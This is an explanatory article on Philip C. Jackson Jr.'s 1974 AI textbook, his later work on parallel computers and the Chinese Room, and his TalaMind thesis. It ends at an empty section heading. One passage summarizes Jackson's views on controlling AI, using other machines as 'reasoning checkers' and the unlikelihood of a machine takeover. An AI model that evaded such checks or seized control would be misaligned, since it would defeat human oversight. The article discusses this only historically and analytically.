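# Philip C. Jackson Jr.: From the 1974 AI Textbook to TalaMind

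## How did Jackson come to write an AI textbook in 1974, and what did it say?

Philip C. Jackson Jr., born in 1949, is an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who published a general textbook on the field in 1974 and earned a doctorate in it from Tilburg University in the Netherlands in 2014. He spent much of the time between working in industrial software. His doctoral thesis described TalaMind, his research approach toward human-level AI, meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Jackson had already taken that goal seriously in the textbook, though he left open whether anyone could reach it.

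### AI research around 1973

The AI that Jackson set out to describe was mostly symbolic. A symbolic AI program stores knowledge as explicit symbols, such as logical formulas or a coded description of a chessboard, and reasons by applying rules to them. Much of what these programs did was heuristic search, which means looking for a solution by trying sequences of steps. The number of possible sequences grows far too quickly to try them all, so the program uses rules of thumb (heuristics) to choose which ones to pursue.

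Researchers openly disputed how far these methods would go. In its April newsletter, SIGART (1973), the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, reported a quarrel in Britain. The Science Research Council there had commissioned Sir James Lighthill to examine the future of the field and advise on its funding. As far as the newsletter's editor, Steve Coles, could tell, the report had so displeased AI workers that the council had not yet released it. The same issue printed an attack from inside computing. John Laski of the University of Essex argued that automatic theorem proving, the attempt to have computers find proofs in formal logic, had stalled far below what its pioneers had reasonably expected. He thought this was because researchers had borrowed their formal systems from logicians, who want as few parts as possible in a system they plan to study, whereas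 someone constructing proofs needs a rich set of tools.

There was also optimism and money. Jerry Gleason of SRI, the Stanford Research Institute, returned from two weeks in Japan and described an eight-year, 100-million-dollar government program in pattern recognition and a Hitachi system that could look at an assembly drawing and build the structure from blocks. But according to SIGART, while a few institutions such as MIT, Stanford and SRI had put many man-years into building their own robot hardware, many other universities with computer science research could not afford to. A student or programmer elsewhere had to learn about AI mostly by reading, and much of the literature was scattered through conference proceedings and laboratory memoranda.

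### Where the book came from

Petrocelli Books of New York published *Introduction to artificial intelligence* (1974) when Jackson was about 25. The book had 453 pages, including 45 pages of bibliography. Nils Nilsson of SRI had published a text on problem-solving methods in 1971, so Jackson's was not the first book available to students, but the broad textbooks by Bertram Raphael, Patrick Winston and others came later in the decade.

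There is little evidence of how so young an author came to write the book, and nearly all of it comes from Jackson himself. In the preface to the Dover reissue of *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence*, which keeps the 1974 text, Jackson (1985) thanks some two dozen people for their contributions to his work. They include John McCarthy, who named the field; Arthur Samuel, who wrote a famous checkers-playing program; Raphael; Edward Feigenbaum; and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Several of them worked at or near Stanford, but the list isn't enough to reconstruct Jackson's biography. He gives no institution or role for any of them, and he thanks them for help "to date", which in 1985 includes the decade after the book appeared.

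There is firmer evidence that Jackson talked with at least one of the field's founders before the book went to press. In a footnote in the chapter on games, he credits an estimate of the size of checkers to a conversation with Samuel. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Philip Chilton Jackson, Jr* lists only one degree, the Tilburg doctorate. Jackson does not name a school in the preface, or an employer for the years he spent writing the book.

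### What the book set out to teach

Jackson opens with a definition of AI as "the ability of machines to do things that people would say require intelligence." He adds that a machine need not use the mechanisms of human thought or develop through the same stages as people. He also mentions a rival conception of AI as the search for a mathematical theory of intelligence, covering both natural and artificial cases, and says that the book leans toward the first view without giving up the second. No such theory existed then, and researchers disagreed about whether one ever would.

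Jackson judges intelligence "on a human level" by the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed. An interrogator holds typed conversations with two hidden parties, a person and a machine, and has to guess which is which. If the guesses are not significantly better than 50% accurate, whichever people take part, the machine has simulated human intelligence. Jackson treats the test as the basic model for much successful work, but he points out that it doesn't show whether the machine can act in the physical world, such as by frying an egg or cleaning a house. He also notes that quite different kinds of machine might pass, and researchers would then still have to find a description that fits all of them.

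The nine chapters move from minds to machines and then to society. The first, unusually for a computing text, covers neurons and synapses alongside what introspection has suggested about intelligence, drawing on Descartes, Plato's cave, Buddha and Lao Tse. Jackson also lists kinds of learning that supposedly bypass reasoning, including knowledge that comes in an instant, "perhaps by a deity", but declines to comment on whether such learning exists. The second chapter explains mathematically what a machine is and which problems no machine can solve. The next chapters cover problem solving, game playing, pattern perception, theorem proving, language, and parallel and evolutionary systems, including machines that reproduce themselves. The language chapter is the longest, and theorem proving, despite Laski's complaint, comes second with nearly sixty pages. The final chapter, "The Harvest of Artificial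 Intelligence", begins with robots and ends with the uses and dangers of AI.

### Minimax, as the book teaches it

The games chapter is a fair example of how Jackson teaches. Its problem is how a program should choose a move in a game such as checkers, where both players see the whole board and whatever one wins the other loses. The game can be drawn as a tree, in which each position branches into the positions that could follow it, down to the ends of all possible games. The final positions have known values, and the minimax method carries those values back up the tree.

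Suppose player 1 has two moves at position A, one leading to a gain of 10 and the other to a loss of 2. Player 1 will take the gain, so A is worth +10. At another position, D, the opponent has three moves, worth +1, −6 and +9 to player 1. The opponent will choose the −6, so D is worth −6 to player 1. The general rule is to take the largest value where player 1 moves and the smallest where the opponent moves, repeating this level by level back to the current position. A player who did this for the whole tree would play perfectly.

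Jackson then calculates why nobody can search the whole game tree. If each position in checkers allows six moves on average and a game lasts 100 moves, the tree has on the order of 10⁷⁸ positions. A machine that took a billionth of a second to generate each position and another billionth to evaluate it would need about 10⁶⁰ centuries. If it considered only the moves a human player would think reasonable, about three per position over 40 moves, it would still need roughly ten centuries, far too long to be useful in a game.

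The program looks only some way ahead and uses heuristics to estimate the value of the furthest positions from features such as the number of pieces each side has. It then applies minimax to these estimates. Jackson expected this to beat a direct estimate of the current position because such estimates are often more accurate near the end of a game, and looking ahead lets the program make them closer to the end.

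Another shortcut, the alpha-beta technique, saves work without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found that its first possible move is worth 0.2, and then discovers that one of the opponent's replies to the second move would bring that move's value down to 0.1. It can stop examining the second move, because the other replies can't raise its value above 0.1. When the program examines the best moves first, the technique reduces the effective number of branches at each position to about its square root, so the program can look nearly twice as far ahead for the same effort. The saving depends heavily on the order. When Jackson has the reader work his example tree again from right to left, the reader has to evaluate almost every position.

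### Could machines match people?

Jackson's official answer is that nobody knows. Machines can display some forms of learning and intelligence, and "Whether 'some' means 'all' is, scientifically speaking, an open question." He gives modest reasons for optimism. Human intellect depends on the brain, which appears to be a finite structure of cells, and machines had begun to outdo people at particular tasks. His chief example is Samuel's checkers program, which had learned to play better than Samuel. Jackson also credits it, rather generously, with championship-level play.

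Jackson also considers the opposite possibility, that the universe contains things no finite description can capture, and that human thought is one of them. Mathematicians have proved that some entities cannot be completely described mathematically. But Jackson doubts that anyone could prove this of a thing in the real world, because one can only show that science has not explained it so far. He also doesn't think the unsolvable problems of logic settle the question. The best known in computing is the halting problem of determining whether any given program will ever stop, which no general procedure can solve. In his 1985 notes, Jackson remarks that such problems limit machines no more than they limit people.

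Jackson argues well for agnosticism in the early chapters, but he is noticeably less agnostic in the last. There he writes that the evidence in the book makes it "seem likely" that AI research will succeed, and that machines will come to show most, if not all, human mental abilities. This is compatible with the early chapters, since an open question can still have a likelier answer. But the evidence consists of programs that each do one narrow thing, and Jackson gives no argument that such programs add up to a general intelligence. He does name a result that would count against his view. If more than a hundred years of research failed to produce a general artificial intelligence, he says, many scientists might come to doubt that man and his universe are finitely describable.

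### The dictator and the well-natured machine

Jackson then assumes that AI succeeds and imagines two worlds that might follow. Under the heading "The Machine as Dictator", he discusses a fear he had often heard in conversation, that AI would leave everyone "living in a machine", and calls it highly plausible. He starts with the problem of control, asking how people can make sure that a machine seeking certain ends will use means they find agreeable. Part of the answer comes from the book's account of problem solving, in which a programmer can forbid solutions that pass through certain states. Jackson also reprints the novelist Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival last, and he sees no reason in principle why programmers could not implement them. This understates the difficulty, because a rule against harming people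 is useful only to a machine that can recognize harm. Jackson concedes that AI researchers had not looked deeply into giving machines ethical values, but he thought they would probably not need to for a few years.

Jackson is better on the problem of understanding a machine's reasoning. Even if a machine printed out all its reasoning, people might have to act on its advice before they had time to understand it. Jackson proposes using other machines as "reasoning checkers" to corroborate the first, and adds that it would be essential to know what side effects the first machine's reasoning might have on the checkers. The same concern applies today when people use one AI model to monitor another.

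Jackson thinks it highly unlikely that a machine intelligence would arise by accident and take over. He sees a more significant danger in a human dictator with a limited supply of intelligent machines, who could use them for complete censorship and surveillance. He points to work on an "electronic battlefield" and to computerized files on American citizens, and notes that the Department of Defense, through its research agency ARPA, was paying for most AI research in the United States. That research was unclassified and open to the public, he says, but he would rather see science "supported in its own light".

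"The Well-natured Machine" describes a happier future, in which people and machines live in symbiosis, a relationship that benefits both. Machines take over much of the labor of running an economy and help with food, housing and ecological crises. Each home has a terminal that gives access to the world's public information and to a general problem-solving AI, for about the price of electricity or water. This prediction has aged better than anything else in the chapter. Jackson gives only a "very perhaps" to household robots and robot chauffeurs. He expected none of this for at least a decade and was glad of the time to think. He closes by saying that even if all of it came about, people would still have work to do and could still be unhappy, though with less cause to suffer needlessly.

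### Reception

Little evidence remains of how the book's first readers received it. The bibliography site dblp, in its listing for *SIGART Newsletter, Volume 47*, records a one-page item on the book in August 1974, but under Jackson's own name, so it is hardly an independent review. Better evidence comes from the computer magazine BYTE, where Roberts and Jenal (1981), in *Book Review*, discussed a new and more formal textbook by Nilsson. They suggested that readers uneasy with formal methods might prefer an overview of the field, and named three, by Winston, Jackson and Pamela McCorduck. This fit Jackson's aim, since he had meant much of the book for people with no previous training in computing. A much later reader, in the blog review *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence, by Philip Jackson Jr*, found the writing clear and the first half insightful, but thought most of the information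 outdated and the more technical second half slow going.

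## What did Jackson do between the textbook and the doctorate?

Jackson spent most of his working life outside AI research. In a 2019 preface, he writes that he worked in software development and information technology until he retired in 2010. He says the work was not theoretical research, though some of it involved applications of AI. The author note for the Dover edition of his thesis, Jackson (2019), credits him with "extensive experience in software design and development" but names no employer. Tilburg awarded him the doctorate for that thesis, *Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2014), on 22 April 2014, when he was in his mid-sixties.

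Jackson kept thinking about AI while he worked in industry. He proposed a new kind of computer in 1979, designed a concept-forming system in 1984 and published a new edition of the textbook in 1985. There is less evidence about the 25 years after that.

### A trillion operations a second

The 1979 proposal was for machines made of 100,000 or more microprocessors, which together would perform a trillion operations a second. Each processor would have to perform 10 million operations a second in a machine with 100,000 processors (10¹² ÷ 10⁵ = 10⁷), or 1 million in a machine with a million processors.

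The microprocessors of the time were slower than that. Intel's 8086, introduced in 1978, executed well under a million instructions a second, but by the end of the 1980s manufacturers were selling chips that could execute 10 million.

Getting so many processors to work on one problem was harder. Some steps in a computation have to wait for the results of others, and during those steps most of the machine sits idle. The computer designer Gene Amdahl had pointed out in 1967 how severe this limit is. If a fraction *s* of the work must be done one step at a time, *N* processors speed up the job by a factor of 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*). When *s* is just 1%, 100,000 processors finish the job only about 100 times faster than one. To get even half the machine's full speed, a programmer would have to reduce *s* to about one part in 100,000.

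Such a machine can divide a heuristic search among its processors, which explore different branches of the tree at the same time. But the alpha-beta technique in Jackson's textbook saves work by using results from earlier branches, and searching all the branches at once loses some of that saving. Even a computer a thousand times faster can search only about four moves further ahead in the same time if each position in a game allows six moves.

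The industry took 17 years to reach Jackson's figure. According to Bell's *Ultracomputers* (1992), the fastest computer that year was a four-processor NEC machine with a peak speed of 22 gigaflops, or 22 billion arithmetic operations a second on numbers with fractional parts. That is about a forty-fifth of Jackson's trillion, although the comparison is rough because his "operations" may have been simpler.

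The company Thinking Machines had meanwhile come closer to Jackson's design with the CM-2, which had up to 65,536 very simple processors that all carried out the same instruction at once. Bell reports that it reached about 10 gigaflops on large problems, but that the approach died out because it suited only a few such problems and was uneconomical for ordinary work. In December 1996 Intel's ASCI Red passed a trillion operations a second, using a little over 7,000 microprocessors. Jackson was right that microprocessors would reach that speed, but he overestimated how many it would take.

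### A system that would develop its own concepts

In 1984 Jackson produced a high-level design for a system that would develop its own concepts. A high-level design describes the main parts of a software system and how they fit together, before anyone writes the code.

The programs in the 1974 book mostly got their concepts from their programmers. Samuel's checkers program, for example, learned how much weight to give features of a position, but Samuel had supplied the list of features. If good play depended on a feature missing from the list, the program could not discover it.

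The best-known attempt to do better was AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford in the mid-1970s. It started with about a hundred elementary mathematical concepts and a larger set of rules of thumb for inventing new concepts and judging whether they were interesting. One rule was to look at extreme cases. When AM applied this rule to the divisors of numbers, it picked out the numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes.

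AM eventually stopped finding much of interest. Lenat and John Seely Brown later argued that it had done well partly because Lenat had written it in the programming language Lisp. Small changes to a short Lisp program often produce something mathematically meaningful, but they are much less likely to produce something meaningful in other subjects. Any system like the one Jackson had in mind faces the same difficulty, and a design on paper can't show that the system has overcome it. Jackson still kept the idea, and in *Toward Human-Level Models of Minds* (2017) he explains that a TalaMind system would also create and modify its own concepts.

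### The 1985 edition

When Dover reissued the textbook in 1985, Jackson left the 1974 text unchanged and added a review of research from 1974 to 1984 at the front. During that decade, companies had begun to use expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and Japan had launched its Fifth Generation project to build computers for AI.

The new material has two main arguments, one about whether computers can understand anything and the other about how they will affect employment.

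### Jackson and the Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle published the Chinese Room argument in 1980, six years after Jackson's textbook. He imagines himself shut in a room with boxes of Chinese characters, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. He uses the rulebook to choose which characters to send back, going only by their shapes, and his replies are so good that the people outside think they are writing to someone fluent. But he doesn't understand the questions or his own answers. A computer running the same rules would be doing just what he does, so he concludes that running a program can't be enough to make a machine understand.

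Searle was attacking what he called strong AI, which *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) describes as the view that computers with suitable programs really understand language and could in time match people. He did not object to using computers as tools for studying the mind. But his argument is a problem for anyone who relies on the Turing test, as Jackson had in 1974, because the Chinese room would pass it.

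In 1985 Jackson replied cautiously that computers can emulate understanding, within limits. This doesn't really contradict Searle, who assumes from the start that the room gives perfect answers. It does protect most of what Jackson cared about, since he had defined AI by what machines can do. If a program can read an insurance claim, ask sensible questions about it and reach the right decision, it is useful whether or not anything inside it understands insurance. But Jackson didn't answer Searle's question here, which was about what goes on inside.

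Jackson later replied more boldly that people may themselves process symbols unconsciously. Someone listening to a friend is aware of what the friend means, but not of separating the sounds into words or working out the grammar. That work may consist of applying rules to symbols. If so, human understanding accompanies symbol processing that the person is unaware of, and the fact that symbol processing feels meaningless to the man in the room is weaker evidence than it seems.

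This is a good answer to one part of Searle's case. Some critics had said that even if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system, including the rulebook, does. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not understand a word. Here Searle relies on what the man notices about himself. Unlike an ordinary speaker, the man is aware of the rules he follows but not of any meaning. If much language processing is unconscious, his report may not settle what is going on in his head.

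But the reply doesn't refute Searle. Even if people process symbols unconsciously, their understanding might come from something else about the brain. Searle thought it came from the brain's biology, and he argued that simulating thought doesn't produce thought, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet. To refute him, Jackson would have to show that the symbol processing itself produces the understanding, but he claims only that the two may occur together. Searle also came to reject the premise, arguing in the 1990s that a brain process that could never become conscious, even in principle, is just biology, and that it is a mistake to describe it as following rules.

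The reply also doesn't explain how symbols come to refer to anything. *The Human and the Mechanical*, which judges that Searle's argument still stands, emphasizes this point because understanding a sentence involves knowing how the world would have to be for it to be true. A rule that connects one symbol to another doesn't obviously provide that knowledge, whether or not anyone is conscious of the rule.

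Jackson has since conceded part of this. In *Toward Human-Level Goal Reasoning with a Natural Language of Thought* (2021), he warns that an AI system can represent the grammar of a sentence without understanding its meaning, especially when the meaning involves human feelings. His example is a system with the goal "for John to be happy". It can't fully understand that goal without understanding human happiness, and perhaps it would have to feel happiness to understand it. He says this limitation affects every AI system, including his own design. He also did not claim in the 2017 paper that machines would have human subjective experience. His position is therefore more modest than the strong AI that Searle attacked, and closer to the cautious 1985 reply than the later reply might suggest.

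### Permanent unemployment

In the 1985 edition, Jackson argued that cheaper hardware and better AI could together cause permanent unemployment in jobs at every level. A machine that only emulates understanding can still replace a worker if it does the job well enough and costs less, so an employer has little reason to care who is right about the Chinese Room.

The argument depends on both better AI and cheaper hardware. Better AI increases the number of jobs a machine can do, but employers will still hire people if the machines are expensive. Cheaper hardware removes that obstacle, though only for jobs that a program can do. When both trends continue, machines become the cheaper choice for more and more work, and this isn't limited to manual or clerical jobs.

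The unemployment could be permanent if AI could learn the new jobs too, and more cheaply than people could, because there might be no other work for people to move to. The usual objection is that people have heard such warnings before. When machines took over most farm work, the workers or their children found jobs in factories and offices. But those earlier machines could do only certain things, so people could move to work that the machines couldn't do.

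A better objection, from economists, is that even if machines could do everything better than people, the number of machines would be limited, so it would make sense to use them where their advantage was greatest and leave the rest to people. That is true, but the remaining work might not pay enough to live on. The cheaper the hardware becomes, the less a person can charge for work a machine could do, so the objection is weakest in the very case Jackson was worried about.

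Nilsson, whose textbooks competed with Jackson's, was also worried. He argued in *AI Magazine* in 1984 that AI would greatly reduce the need for human labor and that society would have to find ways to give people an income without a job. Jackson's worry was a change of tone from his 1974 book, which ended with people still having work to do in a world of intelligent machines.

One remedy Jackson suggested was a negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman had popularized in the 1960s. The government sets an income threshold and pays people below it a share of the difference. Suppose the threshold is $20,000 and the share is half. Someone with no income receives $10,000. Someone who earns $8,000 is $12,000 short and receives $6,000, for a total of $14,000. People are always better off earning more, which is the scheme's advantage over a benefit that stops as soon as they find a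 job.

In a world without enough jobs, that advantage would matter less, and the problem would be how to pay for the scheme. Governments raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, which would shrink just as more people needed payments. The money would have to come largely from the owners of the machines. A negative income tax would then share out what the machines produce, and its success would depend on whether governments were able and willing to tax those owners.

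Permanent mass unemployment did not follow in the decades after Jackson wrote. The American unemployment rate averaged about 7% in 1985 and under 4% in 2019. But this is a weak test of his argument, because only one of its two conditions held for nearly all of that time. Hardware became far cheaper, but AI remained unable to do most jobs.

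## What did the 2014 Tilburg thesis propose, and what did its prototype show?

Jackson had asked in the textbook whether machines could match people, and in his doctoral thesis, finished four years after he retired, he asked how to design one that could. The thesis was subtitled *Representation and Computation of Meaning in Natural Language*. His supervisors were the computational linguists Harry Bunt, who worked on meaning and dialogue, and Walter Daelemans, who worked mainly on programs that learn about language from examples.

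In the opening chapter, Jackson explains that progress had been much slower than the field's founders expected. McCarthy told an audience in 2006 that in 1955 he had hoped for human-level AI before many of them were born. For decades researchers had mostly worked on narrower problems such as theorem proving and game playing, which had also filled much of Jackson's textbook. Jackson thought it was time to reconsider Turing's 1950 proposal to build a "child machine" and teach it, and McCarthy's 1955 proposal to create a computer language with some of the properties of English.

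### The three parts of the proposal

Jackson proposed that a TalaMind system use English as its natural language of thought. The system would think in Tala, an internal language that follows English syntax. Programs that process English traditionally translate each sentence into a formal language instead, such as the predicate calculus of mathematical logic, and reason in that language.

The phrase "language of thought" usually refers to the theory that people think in an inner formal language, distinct from English or any other spoken language, as Porot and Mandelbaum (2025) describe in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*. Jackson uses the phrase in a proposal for how to build a machine, which doesn't depend on whether that theory is right. He argues in *Toward Human-Level Goal Reasoning with a Natural Language of Thought* that people can express virtually all their reasoning about goals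 in ordinary language, so a designer can work from what they say without knowing how the brain stores it.

Jackson also proposes his own version of the child machine, an intelligence kernel, which is a system of concepts that can create and modify concepts. Many of them would be executable concepts, procedures in Tala that the system can carry out, inspect and change. Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, had identified the main obstacle to such machines, which is that they can't learn what they can't represent. Jackson takes this as a reason to work on the representation first. English is a promising choice because its speakers can describe a new idea in old words and then name it. But being able to express a new concept doesn't help the system find one, which was the harder problem for the concept-forming system Jackson had designed in 1984.

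The remaining part comes from cognitive linguistics, which studies language as part of how people think. A mental space is a small, temporary picture of a situation that someone builds while thinking or talking. If Ben thinks the grain is safe but hears that Leo believes it is poisonous, he can set up a space for Leo's beliefs in which it is poisonous, without changing his own. A conceptual blend combines parts of two such spaces into something new. For example, the idea of a computer virus combines a program with an infection, which led people to think of programs that "immunize" a machine. Jackson wanted a TalaMind system to use mental spaces for reasoning about beliefs and possibilities, and blends for imagination.

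### A thought in Tala

Jackson's prototype represents the thought "I want to examine grain" as a nested list. The notes after the semicolons explain each line:

```
(want (wusage verb)            ; "want", used as a verb
  (subj ?self)                 ; its subject is the agent itself
  (obj                         ; its object is another clause:
    (examine (wusage verb)     ; "examine", also a verb
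      (subj ?self)             ; with the same agent as subject
      (obj (grain (wusage noun))))))   ; and "grain" as object
```

The structure matches that of the English sentence, except that the infinitive "to examine" becomes a clause with its own subject. When the prototype displays the thought, it replaces the variable `?self` with the agent's name and prints "Ben wants Ben to examine grain." In a message to an online forum, Jackson (2019) explained that Tala uses dependency grammar, which links each word to the word it depends on, as "grain" depends on "examine" here, but that the approach would also work with other kinds of grammar.

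An executable concept can act on this thought by matching patterns. When someone gives an agent something it wants to examine, one concept in the prototype makes the agent examine it. Suppose Leo gives Ben some grain. The system matches "grain" to the variable X in the concept's first condition, then searches Ben's goals for a wish to examine X. It finds the list above, so Ben examines the grain. The same concept would work for a stone or a loaf.

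Because the concept is a Tala structure, another executable concept can take it apart and change a step. Programmers had long been able to write programs that modify programs, and Lisp, the language McCarthy designed, makes this fairly easy. Jackson's addition was to put the procedures in the same English-like form as the agent's other thoughts, so that an agent could think about a procedure the way it thinks about grain.

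### Three levels of concepts

Tala belongs to the linguistic level, the highest of three in the TalaMind architecture. This level also has a conceptual framework, where the agent keeps its goals, its picture of reality and any hypothetical situations it is considering. The processes that work on these are part of the same level.

The archetype level, below the linguistic level, represents categories in forms other than sentences. One form is the radial category, which has a central example and less typical ones around it. A loaf is a central example of bread, and a cracker is near the edge. Another is the conceptual space, which places things along dimensions such as sweetness or thickness, so similar things lie close together. The lowest level, the associative level, would normally connect the system to the outside world, using methods such as neural networks. A network at this level might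 recognize bread in a camera image, while the archetype level represents what is typical of bread and the linguistic level holds the thought that Leo wants some.

Jackson adapted these levels from the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, who in 1995 described linguistic, conceptual and subconceptual ways of characterizing an observation. Jackson renamed the middle level because he considers all three conceptual. Gärdenfors had mainly considered formal languages at the linguistic level. Jackson added Tala, the conceptual framework and the processes.

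The thesis is mostly about the linguistic level. Jackson left open which methods to use at the other two levels, so TalaMind is a broad class of possible systems. The thesis also doesn't explain how to turn a network's response to a camera image into the right Tala sentence, which is one of the hardest parts of the design.

### Judging a mind by its design

In 1974 Jackson used the Turing test as his standard for human-level intelligence. In the thesis he gives three reasons for no longer defining the goal that way. The test measures only behavior, so a machine might pass without any internal process that people would call intelligent. Observers may also disagree about whether the same behavior is intelligent. Finally, the test requires a machine to pass for a human, but researchers may prefer one that is as capable as a person without being a copy of one.

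His alternative is design inspection. Researchers would read a system's code, examine the data structures it builds as it runs, and judge whether the system could in principle support the abilities that distinguish human intelligence, which Jackson calls higher-level mentalities. The main ones in the thesis are natural language understanding, higher-level learning, several kinds of reasoning (including reasoning about one's own reasoning), imagination and consciousness. Higher-level learning includes inventing explanations and testing them, using analogies to understand an unfamiliar subject, and finding new ways to think.

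Design inspection can catch a cheat that the Turing test would miss, such as a program that looks up its replies in an enormous table. But two inspectors who read the same code may still disagree over whether a procedure amounts to imagination, just as two judges may disagree over a conversation. The words "in principle" also make the standard easy to meet, since a general-purpose programming language can in principle support any ability that a computer can have, even if nobody knows how to produce that ability.

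Jackson's treatment of consciousness is more specific. Jackson accepts the objection that a system with no awareness of itself or of what it is doing can't have human-level intelligence. Adapting a list by the researchers Igor Aleksander and Helen Morton, he requires six kinds of observation for what he calls artificial consciousness. The system must observe:

- the world around it
- its own place in that world
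- its thoughts
- time, including the past and possible futures
- things it only imagines
- the fact that it is observing

An agent making bread would have to notice the dough, know that it is the one kneading, and be aware of its plan to bake. It would also have to remember the last loaf, imagine a softer one, and recognize that it had been doing all this.

The requirement is achievable because none of this has to involve subjective experience, but it is also easy to meet trivially. A program that records its actions, and then records that it has made a record, has some form of the last kind of observation. Whether that should be called "consciousness" depends on how much the system can do with its records, and the list doesn't specify how much is enough.

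### The discovery of bread

The prototype has two simulated characters, Leo and Ben, each a Tala agent with its own concepts. They exchange Tala expressions and act in a simulated environment. An observer sees a story in English sentences about what they do, perceive and think. Each agent also has subagents that send Tala expressions to one another, which Jackson presents as a kind of talking to oneself.

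In the bread simulation, Leo has more grain than he needs and wants Ben to make it edible. Ben asks Leo for some grain to experiment with, and Leo gives it to him. Ben then looks for an analogy with a food he already knows. If people have to remove part of that food before eating it, he considers whether the same is true of grain. He finds a way to make flat bread, decides that people might prefer it thick and soft, and works out how to change his method. Because the method is an executable concept, revising it is an example of what Jackson calls self-programming.

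Jackson acknowledges that "All of the concepts in the simulation are predefined," although the transcript reads like a discovery. *Toward Human-Level Goal Reasoning with a Natural Language of Thought* lists Tala sentences that he wrote in advance, including Leo's wish for edible grain, a rule about when to draw an analogy with a known food, a rule for preferring thick, soft food to flat food, and even Ben's goal of making thick, soft bread.

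The system still matches general rules to particular situations, creates goals from them, chooses actions and removes a goal when the agent has achieved it. What each agent does affects what the other perceives next, so the story comes from a chain of steps rather than a stored script. Some rules are quite general. The logic behind the food analogy, for example, can apply to any action that an agent can perform on one thing and wants to perform on another.

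The prototype is evidence that a program can carry out a chain of reasoning in English-like structures, but not that it can discover anything its author has not prepared for. Lenat's AM, despite its problems, did get beyond its starting list. A comparable test for Ben would give him an unfamiliar material and general knowledge that Jackson had not selected with bread in mind. The agents also perceive their world as ready-made Tala concepts, so Ben never has to recognize grain by sight or find out by touch that dough is sticky.

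### The farmer's dilemma

In the other simulation, Leo and Ben each imagine what the other will think and do. The puzzle usually called the "farmer's dilemma" comes from the philosopher David Hume. Two neighbors have crops that ripen at different times, and both would gain by helping each other with the harvest. But whoever receives help first has no selfish reason to return it, and the other farmer, expecting this, may refuse to help, in which case both lose part of their crop.

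A Tala agent reasons about such a case using what Jackson calls nested conceptual simulation. Leo sets up a hypothetical situation in his conceptual framework and adds a model of Ben, with Ben's beliefs and goals. He then follows what this imagined Ben would do, with a separate branch for each choice. The imagined Ben can also have a model of Leo. Jackson offers the simulation as an illustration of "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for the ability to treat others as having minds of their own.

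The branching resembles the game tree in Jackson's textbook. Minimax assumes that the opponent's gains are the player's losses, whereas Leo has to represent what Ben wants, which may partly overlap with what Leo wants. That is a real advance in what the program can describe. But the branches multiply as they do in checkers, and Leo's prediction can only be as good as his model of Ben. Jackson wrote the concepts for both agents in the prototype, so the simulation doesn't test whether an agent could form an accurate model of a stranger.

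### McCarthy's case for logic

McCarthy's views changed after 1955. From 1958 on, his papers concentrated on predicate calculus as the way to represent knowledge in AI. According to Jackson, McCarthy wrote in 2008 that an AI system's language of thought should be based on logic, not natural language.

McCarthy's article "The Well-Designed Child" is about what a designer should build into a robot, with human babies as the model. He argued that thought has to be faster than speech, since a baseball player must think about where to throw the ball in less time than it takes to say a sentence. The brain also does much of its work in parallel. Thought can refer directly to what the senses are registering, as if by a pointer, but speakers have to use descriptions because they can't give a listener a pointer into their visual cortex. Human thinking also developed from that of animals, which have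 no language. For robots, he recommended logic, possibly with pointers added.

These are good objections to using spoken English inside a machine, but they are weaker against Tala. A Tala expression is a structure in memory that the system never has to pronounce, and it can contain pointers. The associative level could deal with the ball. The objections also don't favor logic in particular, because a logical formula is a kind of sentence too, and animals don't have formulas either. The better argument for logic is that its rules are reliable. In predicate calculus, a small set of rules can derive everything that follows from a set of statements, and the rules never derive a false conclusion from true statements.

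Jackson replies that English can express anything formal logic can, but much of English has no equivalent in any existing logic. English lets people speak without being precise about everything at once, and talk about emotions, irrational behavior and contradictory beliefs.

Jackson's point about contradictions is weaker than it looks. In standard logic, a system that accepts both "grain is edible" and "grain is not edible" can prove anything. But a logician can instead write that Ben believes each statement, and these two claims about Ben are consistent. Jackson's point about the range of English as a whole is stronger. In *A Survey of Computational Semantics*, Bos (2011) considers first-order logic, the basic form of predicate calculus, a good starting point for representing meaning and drawing inferences, but adds that researchers still have to decide how to represent events, tense and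 words such as "it" that refer back to something earlier.

English has its own problem, which is ambiguity. Some of this is fairly easy to deal with. A Tala expression can include a pointer to the intended sense of a word, so an agent thinking about a bank need not keep asking itself whether it means a river bank. Other ambiguities remain even when every word is clear. "Every farmer feeds a dog" may mean that each farmer feeds some dog or other, or that they all feed the same one. In logic these are different formulas:

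∀x (Farmer(x) → ∃y (Dog(y) ∧ Feeds(x, y)))

∃y (Dog(y) ∧ ∀x (Farmer(x) → Feeds(x, y)))

Here ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". The English sentence has the same grammatical structure under both meanings. Jackson (2019), the Dover edition of the thesis, discusses how Tala can represent different interpretations of such sentences or leave the choice open. Leaving it open is useful when the agent doesn't yet know what a speaker meant. But if the agent has to decide whether one dog is getting all the food, it needs to mark which meaning it is using, and those marks would distinguish the two meanings as the order of ∀ and ∃ does.

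Reliable inference takes even more work. The phrases "thick bread" and "fake bread" have the same structure, but only thick bread is bread. Similarly, "Ben managed to bake a loaf" implies that he baked one, but "Ben tried to bake a loaf" does not. A system that reasons directly with English syntax needs this kind of information about individual words, and Jackson expects a complete Tala to have many thousands of word senses. Logicians have found reliable rules for parts of ordinary language, an area they call natural logic. For instance, "every farmer eats bread" implies that every young farmer eats food. But these rules cover only a small part of what English speakers can infer.

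Logic doesn't avoid this difficulty, because someone still has to state in a formula that fake bread isn't bread. The main difference is when the difficulty arises. With logic, most of it comes in translating the English, and the reasoning afterwards is dependable. Tala makes the translation easier, but the system has to be more careful at each step of its reasoning. Jackson makes a good case that English is the better language for representing human thoughts, but he has yet to show that it is better for reasoning with them, and the prototype's small set of prepared sentences couldn't show that. His architecture does allow predicate calculus alongside Tala, so a TalaMind system could use logic where it needed certainty.

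### The limits Jackson states

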